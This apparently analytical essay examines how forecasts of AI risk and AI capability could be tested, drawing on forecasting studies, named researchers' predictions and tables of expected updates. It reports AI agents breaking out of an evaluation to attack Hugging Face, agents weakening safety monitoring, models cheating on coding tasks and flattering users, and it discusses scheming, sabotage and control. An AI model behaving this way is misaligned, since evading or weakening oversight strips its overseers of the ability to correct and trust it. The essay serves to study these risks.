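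The rarity of misbehaviour doesn't settle the matter either. The model in the third item on the list cheated regularly, and neither theory came with a stated rate of misbehaviour, so nobody can say whether the observed rate is higher or lower than either implied. Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of a friendly AI to suspicion of a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies. The cookies could be poisoned, but it would be implausible to believe that without specific evidence. The comparison works for the claim that today's chatbots are secretly plotting, but less well for the claim that their drives are unreliable, because the six cases are specific evidence of unreliable drives.

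The list would be stronger if Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted the cases before they happened. By Lakatos's test, a theory gains little support from fitting facts that were already known. Cotra has a better claim to have foreseen two of the cases, extreme flattery and cheating on coding tasks. The model in her 2022 scenario learns to pursue high ratings, by deception if necessary, and both cases are mild versions of this. However, this part of her argument does not depend on AI having alien drives. Barnett and colleagues themselves regard flattery and cheating for reward as among the most plausible future risks, because existing systems already show both.

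In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the worry about alien drives has real force. But he is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AI of intermediate ability, which could help people make later systems safe. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing before anyone trains them to be useful, so human ways of thinking are at least available to shape their motivations. Nothing similar was available when evolution shaped humans, which weakens the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on.

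### The incidents of 2026

The cases on that list mostly involved chatbots or staged tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI reported that other agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions. The company said it could not fully explain why.

Nobody named these events in advance, but several people had said what they expected from agents roughly like these. Barnett's prediction is the most useful because he made it to a pessimist who disagreed. In an exchange about GPT-4, he predicted that over the next few years models would become much more capable of acting on their own and would stay about as willing to accept correction and shutdown. The pessimist, who put the chance of doom above 50%, thought the usual methods of training AI to accept correction would probably fail once agents became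 much more capable, though he said they might work. The pessimist proposed looking for a bet, but Barnett preferred to wait and be proved right, since the pessimist expected the critical period to come so soon.

The incidents favour the pessimist, since an agent that weakens the monitoring of its own behaviour has become harder to correct. They don't refute Barnett, because nobody measured how often GPT-4 resisted correction in comparable work, and a few incidents among an enormous number of tasks might be compatible with "about as willing". But two years without such incidents would have surprised him less.

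Barnett and colleagues were more accurate about the middle range they described in November 2025, in which AI can sometimes resist control and people fix the problems as they appear. AI has since sometimes resisted control, as the first half of that description says. Barak, who is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, had predicted increasingly large failures on the way to very powerful AI, and the incidents fit his view particularly well.

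Yudkowsky and Soares say that a competent AI with aims of its own would behave well until it could win. The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not fit this view neatly, because they did not wait, and people caught them. Yudkowsky could answer that these agents were not yet competent enough to hide, which is probably true. But then his theory allows weak AI to misbehave openly and strong AI to behave perfectly, and he needs to specify the level of ability at which the change should happen. Otherwise, he could count either kind of behaviour as support for his theory.

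Andreessen's view fares worst. He wrote in 2023 that AI can't want anything, and nobody who believed this would have expected agents to pursue an aim well beyond their task. He could reply that the agents were only following their instructions badly, but agents can do harm that way too.

The incidents also partly raise again the fear that Barnett thought language models had resolved. He was right that a chatbot usually does what its user means. But an agent that weakens safety monitoring during a routine job may have understood what its employer wanted, or it may have taken its instructions too literally. As long as OpenAI can't tell which, both the old worry about specifying goals and the worry about making AI care about them remain open.

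### Who forecast AI's abilities best?

Pessimists have also predicted what AI would be able to do. Some of the best evidence on such forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI achieved.

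| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But the superforecasters weren't sceptical about technology in general. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

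Yudkowsky and Christiano had publicly disagreed about the Olympiad a few months before the tournament. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal by 2025 at least a 16% chance and Christiano gave it about 8%. Neither expected it, but both were much closer than the superforecasters. Because Yudkowsky thought the medal about twice as likely as Christiano did, someone who had trusted them equally on this question should now favor his view about two to one. The result supports Yudkowsky's view of how suddenly AI's abilities would grow, but it has no direct bearing on whether those abilities will kill us.

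Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is harder to score because it describes a single course of events up to 2026 without a probability for each event, so it can't go in the same table. People also remember it partly because it proved accurate, and have forgotten other scenarios from that year. Still, a company or government that planned around it would have been better prepared for the last five years than one that relied on the median superforecaster.

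The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants' accuracy on short-term questions was related to their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so these results don't show whose view of the long-term danger others should adopt.

This was a weak test for AI in particular. Only 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved, and many of those concerned energy or weapons. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, so their records give little reason to trust one group's view of the risks over the other's. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend.

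### Why being right about capability doesn't confirm the danger

Suppose you think fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that AI has a 20% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. When AI wins the medal, your confidence in fast progress should rise from 50% to 80%. But if you think catastrophe has a 30% chance at either speed, your estimate of the danger stays at 30%, because the medal is evidence about speed and not about whether AI will stay under control.

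Now suppose you think fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves people less time to test each system. You put the chance of catastrophe at 40% if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow, which again makes 30% overall. After the medal, your estimate rises to 36%. A correct forecast of capability can therefore support the pessimists a little, but only for someone who already thinks fast progress is more dangerous. An optimist who had forecast the same medal could accept every number about progress and still reject that view.

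Forecasters who underestimated AI are in a similar position. A superforecaster who thinks catastrophe is unlikely mainly because very capable AI is a long way off has good reason to worry more after underestimating the progress of the last few years. If the superforecaster instead expects people to find and fix problems as they appear, an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics is no evidence against that view, but repeated cases of agents concealing their behaviour would be.

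## What observations could settle the matter

A pessimist and a critic have to agree on terms before AI research is automated if they want to find out which of them is right about it. They need to describe the capability well enough for outsiders to recognise it, and say how soon afterwards any harm should appear. Each also has to say how much their estimate of the danger will change if harm appears, and how much if it doesn't. This applies to the critic as well as the pessimist, because the critic's view can't be refuted if they never say what would be alarming.

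The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", defines one capability in a way outsiders could check. Its "Automated Coder" arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Managers know which they would choose, and journalists can ask them. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and anyone could see that he had kept the same definition of the capability.

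"Recursive self-improvement" works much less well as a test. Two METR researchers (2026) point out that some people use the term whenever AI's abilities help to improve AI at all, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no people involved. It has already happened by the loosest definition but not by the strictest, so someone who predicts disaster from it can decide afterwards whether the prediction was due. The researchers prefer to ask whether the acceleration sustains itself, and they helped draw up a list of data that AI companies could release to help answer that question. Outsiders need such data because they can't fully check METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled.

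If people state in advance how much each possible result would change their confidence, others can see whether they would count only one kind of result. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and would lower that to 6.2% if a certain event happened. The event has a 20% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, the estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 25%. So a pessimist who would be much less worried if the event happened has to be slightly more worried if it doesn't.

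### Two groups look for a question that would move them

Rosenberg and colleagues spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for such events with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 worried participants were all specialists, recruited through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, which takes the risks of AI unusually seriously. The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

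The participants disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Since nobody can wait until 2100 for the answer, the participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible.

Neither side persuaded the other. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out. Those three had become more hopeful about precautions, rather than deciding that the danger had been exaggerated.

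One of the best questions the researchers found was whether METR or a similar group would report before 2030 that AI could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If the answer was no, the worried group would become somewhat less worried, because AI would have improved for years without acquiring these abilities. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. The researchers calculated that, averaged over both possible answers, learning the result should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A surprising answer could narrow it more.

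This is close to the capability that Anthropic downgraded to a checkpoint in October 2024. People on both sides had said it would change their minds, so a pessimist who now dismisses it is giving up one of the few tests the two groups agreed on.

AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities turned out to be poor tests. The worried group most wanted to know how alignment research would go, and the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would seek power in harmful ways and whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute remarks that people who disagree this much probably won't find one question that settles the matter, because if it existed they would already disagree less.

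Scientists who test rival theories together face a similar problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from one such project, explains that every theory must make a prediction about the experiments. The search for such experiments can lead to compromises that test something peripheral to the theories. The same could easily happen with AI. Both sides can predict benchmark scores, but neither side's view of the danger depends much on those scores.

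The two groups agreed about much of the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. So most of these sceptics did not think AI was safe, but they thought the world usually changes slowly. An uneventful decade can't show whether they are right about the centuries after it.

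Both groups found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds. This is reasonable if the peers have seen something new, which the researchers think is the likelier explanation. But if everyone waits for the others to change their minds first, the whole group may keep its view.

Such stubbornness also occurs outside arguments about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* collected the experiences of scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% that nobody had, and about 41% that it was complicated.

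### What faster AI research would settle

Unlike the 2023 study, METR (2025) concentrated on the automation of AI research. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed, and what would happen to society if it did.

The study defined tripling as a two-year period ending before 2029 with as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. It measured progress in "effective compute", meaning how much more computing power the old methods would have needed to match the new model. The last qualifying period starts in January 2027, so an acceleration that begins in 2028 would come too late to count.

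| What METR asked about | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress triples in speed before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

If AI beat people at month-long research, a 12-point gap between estimates about speed would shrink to 2.5 points. Nearly all of the change would come from the superforecasters, whose estimate would more than double. Success at day-long research tasks would not have the same effect, because many participants already expected it by 2027. It was fair of them to discount that test before AI passed it, though doing so afterwards would have looked like an excuse.

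The disagreement about consequences was much more persistent. Both groups thought extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID, were more likely if AI progress tripled in speed. Their estimates rose by similar proportions, which can widen a disagreement. If one person goes from 18% to 36% and another from 0.5% to 1%, they have responded equally to the evidence, but the gap between them has doubled. Supposing a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap between the groups either.

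Automating AI research could therefore settle most of the argument about how fast AI will improve, but leave people almost as divided about whether it is dangerous. The study had only 18 participants, and METR treats its results as suggestive at most. Some of the remaining disagreement may also come from participants interpreting the question differently. The experts generally assumed that a tripling of speed meant AI as generally capable as people, while the superforecasters were split on this.

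### Forecasts that 2027 and 2028 will test

Several people have since made forecasts that others can check soon. On November 16, 2026, Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of AI taking over within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his three-year estimate, which assumes that AI companies take no proactive steps. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

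Christiano's argument involves the automation of AI research, but the danger he describes comes when people can no longer control what that process produces. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing. If so, Christiano has changed the date rather than the threshold, but this is a sympathetic reader's impression, not a quotation from 2016.

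If no takeover has happened by November 2027, people may well treat that as a refutation of Christiano. It would be only weak evidence against him, because he and his critics both think a takeover within a year is unlikely. Suppose someone trusts Christiano and a critic equally, and the critic puts the risk at 0.1% a year. After one year without a takeover, their confidence in Christiano should fall from 50% to about 47%. After three years in which companies take no precautions and no takeover happens, it should fall to about 33%. Christiano's forecast about superintelligence is easier to test. If the critic gives superintelligence a 2% chance of arriving within a year at full speed, and it doesn't arrive, confidence in Christiano should fall from 50% to about 40%.

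Whether observations can settle the matter depends on what counts as slowing down. If nothing happens in 2027, Christiano could point to Anthropic's pause in releases and its delay in training, and critics could answer that companies barely slowed down. The two sides should agree on a definition now. A pause in releases alone shouldn't count for much, because the process Christiano fears takes place inside the laboratory. A long delay in training, or a rule against using new models to build their successors, should count for more.

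Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize critics, on Patel's podcast later in November. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50%, and Erdil about 20%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Someone who trusts both equally, and takes Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, should favour Kokotajlo by 71% to 29% if this happens and Erdil by 62% to 38% if it doesn't. Erdil also made smaller predictions for 2027: AI that can beat any game sold on Steam, the video game store, and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. So at least one critic has made the kind of checkable predictions that critics demand of pessimists.

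They also disagreed about how well AI will treat people once it greatly exceeds them in numbers and ability, and about whether the good behaviour of most current AI is evidence of this. Checking either man's predicted date for superintelligence will not settle that disagreement.

Naam expects AI to keep improving far faster than almost any other technology, but thinks the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself. He estimates that it is only a tenth to a fifth as strong as it would have to be. At that strength, a 10% improvement in AI would lead to a further improvement of only 1% to 2%, then a much smaller one, and so on, for a total of between 11% and 12.5%. In a self-sustaining loop, each 10% improvement would lead to at least another 10%.

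Naam's estimate therefore rules out software progress that keeps accelerating while the number of chips and staff stays the same, but it allows for one large speed-up. He gives no deadline. To make his view testable, he could say how many model generations of sustained acceleration he would accept as proof that he was wrong.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, holds a similar view. In March 2026, he argued in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is helping to improve itself but that this won't lead to a fast takeoff, and he predicted at least a year of rapid progress. In September 2026, he recalled in *Where I stand on RSI* that the main risks people had debated loudly in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast. That is a fair criticism of those forecasts, and readers could judge how much it matters if everyone involved had written down a capability, a period and a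 probability.

Patel, by contrast, has shortened his timeline. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

| Forecaster | Result that would count most against the forecast |
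|---|---|
| Christiano | Companies develop AI at full speed for three years, and no AI takes over |
| Kokotajlo | No AI exceeds every human expert by January 2029 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces such an AI by then |
| Patel | No AI matches the best AI researchers by the end of 2028 |
| Naam | Software progress keeps accelerating with the same chips and staff |
| Narayanan | AI becomes able to do every research task, and progress suddenly jumps |

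Only Christiano's row concerns a catastrophe. The others are about speed, which is easier to forecast and to check.

### Where the danger threshold could move next

"The automation of AI research" covers a long stretch of progress. At first, AI doubles the pace of research while people direct the work. Later, it replaces all the researchers, and after that it exceeds the best human experts in every field. A pessimist could move the danger threshold from each stage to the next after a year passes without the predicted harm.

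Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, usefully distinguishes the stages. The AI Futures Project calls two of them the "superhuman AI researcher", which can take over AI research but may be narrow, and the "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz thinks the first would quickly lead to the second. Mowshowitz also distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from a visible takeover.

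That last distinction is reasonable, but it gives pessimists another way to avoid being proved wrong. A pessimist could say in 2029 that humanity passed the point of no return in 2027 without noticing. Anyone who thinks this could go unnoticed should say for how long, and what investigators would find if they looked. Investigators might, for example, ask a company to retrain or switch off its most capable system and see whether the company can do it.

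The pessimists do not all place the danger at the same stage. Clymer and colleagues expect the danger of sabotage to begin when AI does most of a laboratory's research. Christiano's warning is about superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares's is about AI that can take the planet's resources for itself. If nothing terrible happens in the year after Anthropic's declaration, none of them will have to change their threshold. But someone will have shifted the goalposts if they say today that the danger begins when the pace of research doubles, then say in 2028 that it begins when AI has replaced every human researcher.

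Critics can shift the goalposts just as easily. Narayanan distinguishes six things that people confuse: handing a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. The distinctions are useful, but a less careful critic could move from one to the next, saying each time that AI has automated only the easy part. Narayanan avoids this because he predicts no sudden jump even if AI can do 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs. His prediction remains untested, because the highest level of automation on a chart that Anthropic published, which he takes to mean full autonomy on a task, stands at 0%.

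How much a year without a visible loss of control should count as evidence depends on the stage. The next table uses invented numbers. A pessimist and a critic have each written down the chance of a visible loss of control in the year after each stage, and an observer starts out trusting them equally.

| Stage AI has reached | Pessimist's chance of loss of control in the next year | Critic's chance | Observer's confidence in the pessimist after a quiet year | Observer's confidence if control is lost |
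|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the pace of AI research | 1% | 0.1% | 49.8% | 91% |
| Replaces all AI researchers | 10% | 0.5% | 47.3% | 95% |
| Exceeds every human expert | 40% | 2% | 35.4% | 95% |

The fourth column assumes that the earlier years were quiet as well. The first quiet year is almost no evidence against the pessimist's view, because the pessimist also expected it to be quiet. By the last stage, a quiet year is a good deal of evidence against that view, and several in a row would nearly refute it.

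A pessimist can protect the theory by putting most of the danger in the last stage and, say, only a 1% risk in the first, but then can't also claim that disaster in the first stage is likely. The pessimist can still argue for drastic measures now by claiming that AI may move through the stages too quickly for anyone to act later. That argument depends on a forecast about speed, which others can check.

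The critic in the table could also be proved wrong. One visible loss of control, at any stage, would almost completely refute the critic's view, and would have refuted it completely if the critic had written 0% instead of 0.1%.

### Results that could mislead everyone

Even with all this written down, a year without incidents would be hard to interpret, because precautions may have prevented them. If Anthropic keeps its promise to log its critical development work and search the logs, it should have a record of any attempts the precautions stopped, such as an agent trying and failing to alter its successor's training data. A year without incidents gives pessimists a reason to worry less only if the company has searched hard for such attempts and found none.

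AI might also behave well because it knows that people are watching. *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be* argues that companies will quickly get rid of any scheming (an AI secretly working against its developers) that they catch, by no longer using the model, training the behaviour out of it, or showing AI systems that scheming gets them caught. Scheming should then first take hold roughly when AI becomes capable enough to get away with it.

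A pessimist could use this to explain away any amount of good behaviour. But the argument also implies that careful companies should catch some clumsy attempts first, so it makes a prediction that could fail. How much a lack of known attempts means depends on how careful the company is. The same post borrows a scale of carefulness from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It runs from a world that coordinates, spends heavily on safety and has ten years to work with, down to a company where only 10 to 30 people care about the problem. At a company like that, a lack of known attempts is poor evidence either way.

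If companies catch fewer attempts each year as AI becomes more capable, AI may have become better behaved or only better at hiding. Researchers could help to tell these apart by training some models to have a secret aim and asking a separate team to find out which ones. If the team reliably finds the planted aims, and finds nothing similar in ordinary models, the decline is some evidence of better behavior. The planted aims would have to be as well hidden as real ones, which nobody can guarantee for AI much cleverer than the researchers.

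Some harm from AI would not be evidence that AI escapes human control. If a terrorist used an obedient AI to design a virus that killed thousands, the AI would have done what its user wanted. The attack would be a strong argument for restricting AI, though pessimists would be tempted to claim it as the disaster they predicted. In its pilot study, METR used disasters on the scale of COVID as one sign of upheaval, and a disaster like this could qualify without showing anything about AI's own aims.

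Finally, a slowdown in progress may be weak evidence about the loop, depending on its cause. METR's researchers list several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, computing power or experiments, and they don't think the evidence for any of them is overwhelming. If progress stalls because chips are scarce, it may start again when new factories open. Conversely, higher output may not mean faster progress. Narayanan warns that individual researchers can become more productive while science as a whole slows down, and he thinks AI makes this worse because everyone uses similar models and arrives at similar ideas.

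### What each side should conclude

| Observation | What pessimists should conclude | What critics should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace of research, people still direct it, and a year passes without serious harm | Almost no change, unless they had called this stage dangerous | Almost no change: AI has not passed the main threshold |
| AI does all the research, and progress soon levels off although chips are plentiful | The argument from speed is largely wrong, but sabotage is still possible | Naam was probably right about the loop |
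| AI does all the research, and progress keeps accelerating with the same chips | They were right about speed, but have not shown that people will lose control | Naam was wrong, and people have less time to find and repair faults |
| AI does all the research for a year, and outside investigators with full access find no sabotage | Sabotage is less likely than they thought | Somewhat more confidence, but less if AI did most of the checking |
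| Companies keep catching agents that resist control, and each repair still works in the next generation | AI's aims are unreliable, but ordinary repair works better than they expected | The middle range that Barnett and colleagues describe is real |
| Companies repair the same fault repeatedly, and each new generation hides it better | Considerably more worry | Considerably more worry: ordinary repair is failing |
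| AI exceeds every expert for several years, and people can still correct it and switch it off | Their central claim is probably wrong | Their view has passed its hardest test |
| An AI system does lasting harm, and its developers can't correct or stop it | They were right about loss of control, though not yet about extinction | They were wrong about control |
| Someone uses an obedient AI to kill thousands of people | No support for their view of AI's aims | No refutation, but the case for restrictions is stronger |

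Some pessimists will object to the row about AI that exceeds every expert, because people can get that evidence only by building the thing pessimists want to ban. That difficulty makes the two rows about repairs especially valuable, since companies can collect the evidence for them now, from models that people can still switch off. Companies would need to publish every serious fault they find, what they did about it, and whether it came back in the next model. Barnett and colleagues expect the repairs to hold, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to stop working when AI becomes capable enough to win. If the repairs begin to fail before then, critics will have good reason to change their minds early. If the repairs hold, pessimists will have to say how much of that success they expect to carry over to stronger AI, and why they don't expect more of it to.
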